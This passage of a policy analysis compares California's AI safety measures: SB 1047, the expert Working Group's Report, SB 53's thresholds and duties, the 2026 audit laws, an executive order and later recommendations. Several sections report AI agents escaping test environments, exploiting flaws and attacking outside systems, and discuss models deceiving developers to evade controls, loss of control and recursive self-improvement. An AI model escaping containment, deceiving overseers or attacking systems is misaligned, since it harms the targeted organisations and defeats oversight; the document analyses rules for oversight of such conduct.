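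Finally, the working group concluded that lawmakers should make it possible to update the threshold numbers and to "change the metrics altogether". SB 1047 would not have met this standard, because it would have let the state agency change only the number.

### Comments on the draft

The draft pleased people who had disagreed about SB 1047. CalMatters reported praise from Senator Wiener, who commended its "thoughtful balance", and from a representative of the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Anthropic welcomed its emphasis on transparency. But Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, thought the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see, and that this could slow bills against harms already documented. The final version contains more evidence about the risks of frontier models, but the Working Group still declined to recommend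 particular legislation.

Stein had a point about documented harms. The Working Group considered the evidence for bias and scams stronger than the evidence for biological attacks, yet most of its new material concerned weapons and loss of control. Its focus on frontier models explains this emphasis.

Many commenters on the scoping chapter emphasized that thresholds must change over time. Some thought compute thresholds were useful and necessary, while others wanted the Working Group to dismiss them more firmly. In response, the Working Group strengthened its criticism of relying on compute alone. It also added material on distillation, more efficient training and modified models, and made clear that impact involves more than the number of people a model reaches.

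Arnold and Bernardo, who defended compute as a first filter, asked for four more tests: how closely a measure tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how easily a company can tell whether the law covers it, and how well the measure will stay accurate. The Working Group's final version still has only three tests. Risk-tracking is the most important omission, because a measure unrelated to risk, such as the number of letters in a model's name, would pass all three. The default rule that a threshold should match the law's aim partly makes up for this, but it gives lawmakers no way to judge how weakly a measure can track risk before they should abandon it.

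Arnold and Bernardo also gave more practical advice about updating thresholds. Companies may fear sudden changes, legislators may fear that an agency will extend a law far beyond its original purpose, and the agency may lack the expertise. They suggested reviews on a fixed schedule, a competent agency with enough resources, and a clause that limits updates to, for example, the most advanced models in at least one domain. These limits matter more if an agency can replace the metric itself, as the Working Group wanted, because that power is much broader than changing a number. The Report offers less detail on who should hold this power or how the law should constrain it.

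The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, objected that risk depends mostly on how a model is used. In *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, it compared using a model to summarize a restaurant menu with using it to summarize a patient's symptoms. It didn't want developers to have to micromanage their customers, and it thought existing laws could handle many problems. The Working Group agreed that agencies might be able to use their existing powers. But it treated the many comments on specific applications, including calls for use-based rules, as outside its scope. It did the same with comments on open and closed models, even though compute is a weak guide to risk partly because it doesn't reflect how developers release their models.

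Other critics thought the Working Group's historical comparisons with tobacco and oil companies were unfair, because AI companies already publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models. The final version says the comparison is not meant to suggest that AI companies have the same motives. Some commenters doubted that California had the technical expertise to regulate AI, and a few were pessimistic about any meaningful oversight. A state that cannot judge capability tests will have to base its thresholds on simpler measures such as compute.

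### How far the conclusions answer the veto

The Working Group's conclusions support Newsom's view that size is a poor measure of risk, and the group gave reasons that he did not. Compute does not reflect how widely people use a model, and models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute. But the conclusions do not support removing size from the law, and a legislator who followed them could still start with a compute threshold.

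SB 1047 was already close to this advice, except that it required annual audits regardless of test results. Requiring audits only when tests showed a dangerous ability would have largely addressed Newsom's complaint that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions.

A compute filter would not have met Newsom's complaint about small models, because it exempts them from testing. The EU's scientific panel offers one solution, because it can alert the regulator to a model of any size. The Working Group cited the panel with apparent approval but did not recommend that California create one.

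Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored high-risk environments and critical decisions is the one the Working Group addressed least. It named hiring, housing and benefits among the uses that could matter for an impact-level threshold. It did not say how much a model must contribute to a decision before a law applies, whether the duties should fall on the developer or the employer, or what those duties should be. Colorado's legislators had to settle these questions for their law on automated decisions. Newsom had asked his experts about frontier models, so settling them was not part of their task.

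## How SB 53 used the Report and where it departed from it

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 follows the Report in relying mainly on disclosure, but it still selects developers by size. It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and added a revenue test, although the Report had warned against generic thresholds based on the developer.

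### From the July bill to the signed law

Early versions of SB 53 dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. On 8 July 2025, three weeks after the Working Group published the Report, Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill to require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He credited the Working Group's recommendations for the new provisions in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

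At that stage the bill covered every developer that had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, Wiener then agreed to amendments that mostly strengthened the bill. They lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. They also required yearly independent audits from 2030 and set penalties of up to $10 million for a repeated, knowing violation that endangered life. But they exempted developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less.

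Further amendments on 5 September undid much of this. They removed the audits, raised the revenue test to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. In its second analysis of the bill, for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) linked the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. The committee's account broadly supports this but does not show which company or group obtained which change.

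### What became of the Report's recommendations

SB 53 follows the Report most closely on published safety plans. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company approaches ten matters, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the risks of using models in-house. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

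SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for how strict a company's safety framework must be. A company could decide to treat only a very high score on a biology test as a sign of danger, publish that threshold and comply. It would then have to follow its framework or face a penalty. Under SB 1047, a court could have considered whether the company's precautions were reasonable.

The law also requires a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The July bill would also have required developers to explain why they decided to release a model, how much access outside evaluators had, and what limits the company put on what those evaluators could tell the public. None of these three duties is in the law. The bill's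 supporters had traced the first to a passage in the Report on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The July version of the bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments for models used in-house. The final law has them send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and the public cannot see those summaries.

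The Report had recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. SB 53 does both. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also file reports. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that does not name the companies.

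SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The July version of the bill included any unauthorized access to a model's weights, but the final law includes it only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign spy copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell the state unless someone was hurt as a result. The Working Group had listed near misses among the useful things that governments learn about from incident reports in other fields, in a passage that the committee quoted in July. SB 53 leaves out most near misses. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

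The final law kept whistleblower protections but narrowed who they cover. The July bill protected contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. The law's new protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover an outside specialist hired to attack a company's model and find weaknesses. This matters because the Working Group valued outside evaluators for their independence, and a contractor who fears losing the next contract is less independent.

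Wiener's version of 8 July did not include independent audits. The committee called this omission a gap between the bill and the Report, compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and persuaded Wiener to add audits. It delayed them until 2030 because commenters on the draft Report had warned that there were too few qualified auditors. The September amendments removed the audits.

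This departed from the Report less than it appears to, because the Working Group had argued mainly for outsiders to assess the risks of the models. The 2030 auditors would have checked whether a company had followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check, so a company with a weak protocol could have passed. In 2026, Newsom signed two separate laws on independent verification and the registration of AI auditors.

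The Working Group also wanted lawmakers to be able to update thresholds and replace the measures behind them. The July version of the bill let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. Business groups objected that this gave an official without expertise in the subject too much control over which developers were covered. The enacted law gives the California Department of Technology only an advisory role. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, it must recommend to the Legislature whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

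This makes SB 53 less adaptable in one respect than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed partly for lack of adaptability. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold, whereas under SB 53 every change needs a new law. However, the Department of Technology has more freedom in what it can propose, since the committee expected it might recommend criteria based on a model's capabilities.

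### Which developers and models the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Unlike SB 1047, it sets no minimum training cost. This fixes a fault in the vetoed bill, which would have covered fewer models as computing got cheaper. Under SB 53, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations will still be a frontier model even if that much computing one day costs $20 million.

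The money test now applies to the company. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a rich company cannot avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. A developer that took in $450 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 becomes large only in 2027.

Adding a revenue test does not address the Report's concern about compute. In its July analysis, the committee quoted the Report's view that compute is an imperfect measure that may work best as a first filter, and presented the revenue test as a response. The Working Group was concerned that compute does not reliably track risk, but revenue does not track risk either. A developer now has the heavier duties only if it meets both size tests, so the revenue test can exempt companies from those duties but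 cannot add a dangerous model that the compute test missed.

The Working Group saw two problems with thresholds like SB 53's revenue test. They can cover huge companies that are only experimenting with AI, and they can miss a small company that builds a risky model. SB 53 avoids only the first problem. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the law unless it trains a frontier model.

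Three imaginary companies show how the tests work together. Company A has $2 billion in revenue and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Company B has trained a model with the same amount of compute but has $80 million in revenue. Company C also has $80 million in revenue, and its largest model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Duty under SB 53 | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No | No |
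| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes | No | No |
| Send the state summaries of in-house risk assessments | Yes | No | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes | Only under general employment law |
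| Run an anonymous internal channel for their concerns | Yes | No | No |
| Pay civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Yes | No | No |

Company B's transparency report only has to give basic product information: the company's website, contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Company B does not have to find out whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. If it does find out, it does not have to publish the result, but it must not mislead people about it.

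As the last row of the table shows, SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If Company B fails to report an incident, it breaks the law but faces no penalty under SB 53, though an employee it punishes for speaking up can still sue. Even for Company A, $1 million is modest, at less than 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company in the top tier. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm would have been at least $10 million.

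Company C has no duties, even if its model scores higher than Company A's on every test of dangerous abilities. The law merely encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller foundation models, and only if they have also trained a frontier model.

Large companies' smaller models are exempt too. Under the July bill, a developer that had trained one model above the threshold had to cover all its foundation models in its safety protocol, unless it explained how it judged that a model posed no material catastrophic risk. The September amendments exempted all models below the threshold. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report for GPT-5, which was for a time its flagship model. The July version would have covered models like this one and spared startups just as well.

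The whistleblower rules are a partial exception. They refer to foundation models in general, so safety staff at Company A or B can use them to report a catastrophic risk from one of their company's smaller models. Company C's staff cannot use them.

The law is also more lenient on fine-tuning than SB 1047 would have been. Under SB 1047, a company that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune someone else's covered model would have taken on a developer's duties. Under SB 53, it probably would not count as a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself used. Distilled models are also not covered unless their own training passes the threshold.

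A compute threshold was less necessary in SB 53 than in SB 1047, because several of SB 1047's duties began before training. Most of SB 53's duties apply when a company releases a model, uses it in-house or discovers an incident, and by then the company could have test results. A compute threshold still helps companies prepare, but the Legislature could have added a capability test for smaller models without creating duties that began before anyone could run the test.

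### "Model risk, not developer size"

Business groups made much the same complaint about SB 53 that Newsom had made about SB 1047. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce quoted his warning about smaller, specialized models and argued that SB 53 repeated SB 1047's mistake. In September, the Chamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote that SB 53 "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited the Report's warning about developer-level thresholds and its example of DeepSeek, a small company with an influential model.

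The objection has some merit. Low revenue doesn't make a company's model safer, and a company with fewer staff and less money may take fewer precautions. The revenue test also protects some companies that are not small. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a model far above that threshold and still avoid the heavier duties.

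But DeepSeek is a poor example of the revenue test's flaws, because the compute test would exempt DeepSeek-V3.2 whatever the company earned. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold. To cover it, legislators would have had to lower or replace the compute threshold as well as drop the revenue test.

The business groups did not propose a definition of model risk that the bill could have used. The July coalition came closest by suggesting that the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks for testing capabilities. No such benchmark was widely enough accepted to serve as a legal threshold, so in the meantime the state would have had to test small companies' models itself or make those companies do it. The same groups also asked for less detailed disclosure and at least 60 days to correct violations without a penalty.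 Together, their proposals would have placed lighter duties on more companies.

Chamber of Progress, another industry association, wanted a threshold based on capabilities, "deployment context, and specific use cases". This was the clearest request to bring Newsom's point about high-risk uses into SB 53. The association also attacked the bill's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but SB 53 had no such threshold, and the association seems to have confused it with SB 1047.

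In the main reply, Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". The Legislature reasoned similarly in its findings, declaring a need to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Anthropic's interests do not explain this position well, since the exemption helps its smaller competitors. However, Anthropic already published a safety framework and model reports, so the law required little new from it.

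This reply works well for Company C but badly for Company B, which by definition is not behind the frontier in compute. Company B could probably afford to document how it tests for dangerous abilities, since that costs little compared with training the model. The case for exempting small companies would have been stronger if SB 53 had kept SB 1047's audits and its bar on release. The burden of compliance is a weaker reason to exempt them from publishing a plan.

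The Legislature conceded part of the objection. It found that foundation models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This is close to Newsom's own prediction, but SB 53 does not assign anyone to watch for that risk. The July bill would have required the Attorney General to send the Legislature a proposal promptly if he found that smaller developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk. The September amendments removed that duty. The Department of Technology's instructions are to keep the definitions aimed at models "at the frontier" and at "well-resourced" developers, which directs its review away from small ones.

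### Catastrophic risk compared with critical harm

The harms that SB 53 addresses are largely those in SB 1047, with different boundaries.

| Element | SB 1047's critical harm | SB 53's catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Financial damage | At least $500 million, but irrelevant for weapons | More than $1 billion in property damage, in every category |
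| Weapons | Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The model gives expert-level help to create or release one |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | On any target, but only by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by the model | Serious crimes with limited human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight |
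| Loss of control | No separate category | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Other harms | Grave harms of comparable severity | None |
| Number of incidents | No limit to a single incident | A single incident |

SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in a few places. A chemical attack that killed nobody but made $2 billion of property unusable could count under SB 53 but not under SB 1047's weapons category. SB 53 also gives loss of control its own category. Its figure of 50 people gives companies and courts a more definite standard than "mass casualties".

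The most important way SB 53 was narrowed was in its coverage of cyberattacks. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find a flaw in a power company's software, write the attack and plan each step, while a gang member directs the work. SB 1047 would have counted the damage if it was large enough and the model had given precise instructions. The July version of SB 53 covered models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The final law covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the gang's attack probably falls outside it. Business groups had complained, correctly, that ordinary software can also assist in an attack, but the exclusion of harms to which the model did not materially contribute would already have covered many such cases.

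The final law is also limited to a single incident, while the July bill included a "scheme, or course of conduct". If a model acting alone stole $5 million from each of 300 companies over a year, the total would be $1.5 billion, but a court might treat the thefts as 300 separate incidents, each far too small to count.

Both measures exclude harm from information that people can get elsewhere, but SB 53 requires that source to be something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its model on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot gives the same instructions. This matches the Working Group's idea of marginal risk, which is measured against older technologies. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage to property.

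SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against "critical harm," whereas SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they handle "catastrophic risk" and then do what they described.

Neither the definition nor the duties depend on whether a model makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. If Company A's model advises officials on disability benefits, the company has the same duties as it would if the model only drafted emails. The transparency report must list the model's intended uses, such as hiring, but no further duty follows from them. A model that acted alone and stole medical records might create a catastrophic risk if the loss of property passed $1 billion, but that would depend on the size of the loss, not on how private the records were.

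So two of Newsom's complaints about SB 1047, that it ignored how people use AI and that it put duties on large models even for basic functions, also apply to SB 53, which he signed. But SB 53's duties are less strict. The developer of the email model now has to publish and follow its own plan, while SB 1047 would have required it to undergo annual audits and answer for whether its precautions were reasonable.

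### How much of the law came from the Report

The Legislature named the Report in its findings, praised its principles and cited its evidence on advances in AI. These findings show that legislators wanted the law to be seen as following the Report, but they do not identify which provisions were based on it.

The best evidence that the Report directly influenced SB 53 is in the law's instructions to the Department of Technology. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law covers them, how complex it is to work this out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These instructions match the Working Group's three practical tests of determination time, measurability and external verifiability, in the same order, and the match is too close to be a coincidence. They also have the same main gap as the tests, since none of them requires the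 department to consider how well a definition tracks risk.

The combination of mandatory and voluntary incident reports probably came from the Report too. The committee quoted the relevant passage and presented the provision as a response to it. SB 1047 had required developers to report incidents, but adding reports from the public closely matches the Report's hybrid system.

Other similarities between SB 53 and the Report predate the Report. SB 1047 already required published safety protocols and independent audits, protected whistleblowers, and used the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 protected whistleblowers before Wiener rewrote it to follow the Report, and major developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks. The committee wrote that the bill drew on SB 1047 and the EU AI Act as well as the Report. The Working Group may have mostly helped Wiener decide which parts of SB 1047 to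 revive and given Newsom grounds for signing them.

Opponents also used the Report. In July the business coalition asked for the bill to follow the Working Group's marginal risk standard, and the September amendments added the exclusion for publicly available information. The coalition also quoted the group's advice to be careful about publishing details of specific vulnerabilities. The July bill had required safety protocols "in specific detail", a phrase the law omits. The Report may have influenced these changes by giving critics arguments for a narrower law.

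The revenue test came from outside the Report. The committee took the original figure of $100 million from a transparency proposal that Anthropic published on 7 July. It listed the increase to $500 million among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, but gave no calculation for it. In their September letter, the business groups still objected to selecting developers by size.

### The law's scope in practice

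SB 53 initially covered very few models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that most of the requirements apply only to developers that pass both thresholds, and that outside analysts estimated only a few models were above the compute threshold. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation praised the two thresholds for making the law's scope clear, but thought the definition of a frontier model could be better.

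Developers can tell more easily than anyone else whether SB 53 covers them. The law does not require a company to publish its training compute or to declare that it is a frontier developer. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders may not know whether it is exempt or breaking the law, which is the problem the Working Group had seen in New York. Even Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is so uncertain that the true figure could be above or below the law's threshold.

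A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie study published on 10 November, listed "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the design choices that California still has to make. Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the study, had both helped to produce the Report. The study defended SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies, but said it should not be the last word. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois now have laws with similar transparency and incident-reporting rules.

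Singer and his colleagues also thought the state needed to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents. By then, they wrote, models had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) described dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. It proposed wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. Under SB 53, a developer has to report such an escape only if it causes injury, death or catastrophic damage, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The law was meant to produce evidence, but because of these limits it may have missed much of what was available in its first year.

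The Department of Technology's first review of the definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official listing for these yearly reviews, shows the due dates but no filed report. Even if the department recommends a lower threshold on time, the Legislature would have to pass a bill, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. The 10^26 FLOP threshold is therefore likely to last until at least the start of 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, as Epoch AI has guessed, abilities that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026 would take 10^24 by then.

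## The return of mandatory standards in 2026

SB 53 lets a company decide how safe its models must be, as long as it publishes the decision and keeps to it. SB 1047 would have given companies much less discretion. Newsom's veto blocked yearly audits, a duty to be able to shut a model down, and a ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, along with the size test, which was his main objection. Two years later he asked state agencies how to bring some of those duties back, and by December 2026 legislators had introduced bills that would go further than SB 1047 in some ways. None of these strict duties has become law so far.

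The return of mandatory standards makes the choice of threshold more important because these standards can impose heavy duties, such as admitting inspectors or stopping training. Defenders and critics of compute thresholds had largely agreed that a crude measure is tolerable only for light duties.

### Disclosure compared with standards

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, and the model scores 75 percent. If the law requires only disclosure, the developer can release the model unchanged after publishing the score. SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own plan. If that plan promises extra safeguards only above 80 percent, the developer can still release this model without them. If the state had set the threshold at 50 percent, the model would need the safeguards regardless of the plan.

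SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, so a court might have decided afterwards that 80 percent was too lax, perhaps because competitors had chosen 50. If the state sets the number, the company knows in advance what is required, which is fairer and easier to enforce. But someone in the state government then has to know the right number and notice when it changes.

An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach". *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published in November 2026, gave the best reason for such an approach. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. According to the study, legislators may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed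 if they wait. A company can revise its published plan within weeks, but a bad number in a regulation might last for years, with every developer working to pass a test that no longer measures danger.

Disclosure works only if someone acts on it. Customers can avoid a chatbot that gives bad answers, but most of the people a pathogen might kill are not the developer's customers, so they have no business to withdraw. Competition makes this worse, because a company that sets itself a strict standard may fall months behind a rival with a lax one. A common minimum standard removes that disadvantage among the companies it covers.

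Mandatory audits without a state standard would add less protection than they seem to, because they could only check whether a company followed its own plan. The audits once proposed for SB 53 had the same limit.

### The two audit laws

California's 2026 audit laws did not go even that far. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, which sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI systems and models, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, which creates a state registry for AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) summarizes the larger batch of AI bills to which they belonged, including one on automated decisions to discipline or fire workers.

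Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of auditors with government credentials. A developer's incentive to use one is legal protection. If someone later sues the company over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability, so the company could present the audit as evidence, but the court could still find it negligent.

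The mandatory standards in AB 1405 apply to auditors. Starting in 2029, anyone who conducts AI audits will have to register and meet standards of independence and reporting. The state's criteria for designating verification organizations are due on 1 May 2027.

The governor's office called these the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The word "requiring" in that headline overstates what the laws do. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* more accurately notes that they don't "ban or audit a single model yet". The laws are mainly useful as preparation. A shortage of qualified auditors had been one obstacle to the audits proposed for SB 53, and a state has a better chance of making audits compulsory later if it recognizes and registers auditors first.

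### The September executive order

Nine days after signing the audit laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. According to Kuang, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their testing environments, reached the open internet and carried out cyberattacks on other companies and websites. That month a researcher had also resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders had endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for slower development.

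Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. He asked them how to place outside safety evaluators in AI companies, have independent bodies verify the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and make developers include a "kill switch". He also wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Kuang described the kill switch proposal as a change of position, since Newsom had vetoed a requirement for one in 2024.

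The incidents support SB 1047's approach of requiring security and shutdown plans before training began. They happened during testing, so duties that begin when a company releases a model would have come too late. The incidents provide little evidence about biological weapons, and they don't support Newsom's warning about small, specialized models, because the agents came from two of the richest developers in the world.

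They also don't amount to the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom demanded in his veto message. He seems to have acted on a series of alarming events. That is reasonable for a governor, but it is closer to Zoe Lofgren's standard of demonstrated harm than to his own.

A governor can use an executive order to direct state agencies, but this one created no new duties for AI companies.

| Measure | Status | What it requires of AI developers |
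|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law, signed in September 2025 | Publish and follow their own safety plans, and report some incidents |
| SB 813 | Law, signed in September 2026 | Nothing; verification is voluntary |
| AB 1405 | Law, signed in September 2026 | Nothing as developers; auditors must register from 2029 |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | Order to state agencies | Nothing |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations to lawmakers | Nothing |
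| Bills of December 2026 | Introduced | Nothing unless they pass |

### The November recommendations

The Government Operations Agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and the design of regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. None of the three leaders of the 2025 Working Group was among the four.

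According to the California governor's office's summary, the agency recommended that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards. Independent organizations would test models and verify compliance throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified protocols for containing a dangerous model and shutting it down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would also have to report more kinds of safety incidents.

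The agency's last major recommendation was to give the state the power to cap the development and use of recursively self-improving AI systems, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Each new model might then design a better one, faster than people could check the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, summed up the recommendation as "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT" in a post reprinted in the governor's office's *What they are saying* (2026). The official summary is milder, because a power to cap would let the state impose a limit, whereas a ban would apply from the day the law took effect.

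The phrase "without human input" could be a loophole. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. If one engineer spends a few minutes approving each new design, a company could claim that a human was involved. California's privacy regulations have a similar weakness for hiring software. For self-improvement, lawmakers would need to specify how much of the research a person must understand as well as approve.

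### Whom the standards would cover

The governor's office advertised "Baseline standards for all AI developers" and wrote that "all AI companies" must follow them. Taken literally, this would include a two-person startup that adapts an open model to summarize contracts and the maker of a small résumé-screening program. But the office did not define an AI developer, and it began the same announcement by proposing independent oversight of "powerful AI models".

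Supporters of the recommendations described a narrower plan. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, agreed with the agency that "significant investment in AI R&D" should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, welcomed the plan for "fixing scoping in existing state laws". Their focus on which companies the rules cover suggests that developers would not all have the same duties.

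The agency probably wants to repair SB 53's categories, not abandon them, and "all" probably means that each covered company must meet the state's minimum instead of writing its own. A modest baseline for every developer, with heavier duties for the largest, would also fit both descriptions. Legislators will have to decide between the two, and the choice matters greatly to small companies.

On the narrower reading, the threshold still depends on size, because research spending measures a company's resources rather than what its models can do or how they are used. Such a threshold would close SB 53's gap for well-funded laboratories that earn little. For example, a company with $80 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have spent about $140 million on the training run alone, at Heim and Koessler's prices. It would probably count as large under a threshold of $100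 million in research spending, but not under one of $1 billion.

A company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train would probably still not be covered, however much it spent, because a spending test would not replace the compute test unless lawmakers also rewrote the definition of a frontier developer. The small specialized biology model and the distilled model used in a cyberattack would not be covered either. A spending test would then address Newsom's warning about small models no better than SB 53 did.

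If the literal reading is right, the standards would cover those models. But Newsom's objection to imposing strict standards on basic functions would then apply more strongly than it did to SB 1047, because the state would be setting standards for small systems too.

### Comparison with SB 1047

| Duty or power | SB 1047 | Enacted law | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | Yes, with a verified protocol |
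| State can order a shutdown | Only by asking a court | No special power | Yes, immediately in an emergency |
| Independent checks | Yearly audits | Voluntary verification | Compulsory, at every stage |
| Who decides how safe is safe enough | A court, under a duty of reasonable care | The company | The state, through minimum standards |
| Duties during training | Yes | Few | Yes |
| General ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | None announced |
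| Special state board | Yes | No | None announced |
| Limits on self-improving AI | None specific | No | Yes |

The shutdown duty is the clearest revival of SB 1047, except that officials could now give the order themselves. Bullock had expected this part to be "kind of silly / not useful" but found useful advice in the agency's account of how emergency powers should work. But the power would work best against large models running on their developers' own computers, and hardly at all against downloaded copies of the cheap open models that best support Newsom's concern about size.

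The new plan would bring back audits in a stronger form. SB 1047's auditors would have visited once a year, while Woodside said the new plan called for "mandatory embedded evaluators". An evaluator who works inside the company can see how it uses a model before release, which a visitor might learn only months later. AVERI thought these evaluators' first priority should be watching for steps toward self-improvement.

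State-set minimum standards are mostly new, since SB 1047 provided only for official guidance alongside the duty of reasonable care. In this respect, the governor's advisers recommended something stricter than the bill he vetoed.

The governor's office did not announce an explicit ban on release like SB 1047's, though a minimum standard might have the same effect. If the law requires a model to pass a test before release, a model that fails can't be put on the market. If failure leads only to a fine or an improvement plan, the company could release the model anyway. Woodside wrote that the state could "require corrective action", which might mean either. The governor's office also announced nothing like SB 1047's nine-member board or its identity checks for customers who buy large amounts of computing power.

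### The bills of December 2026

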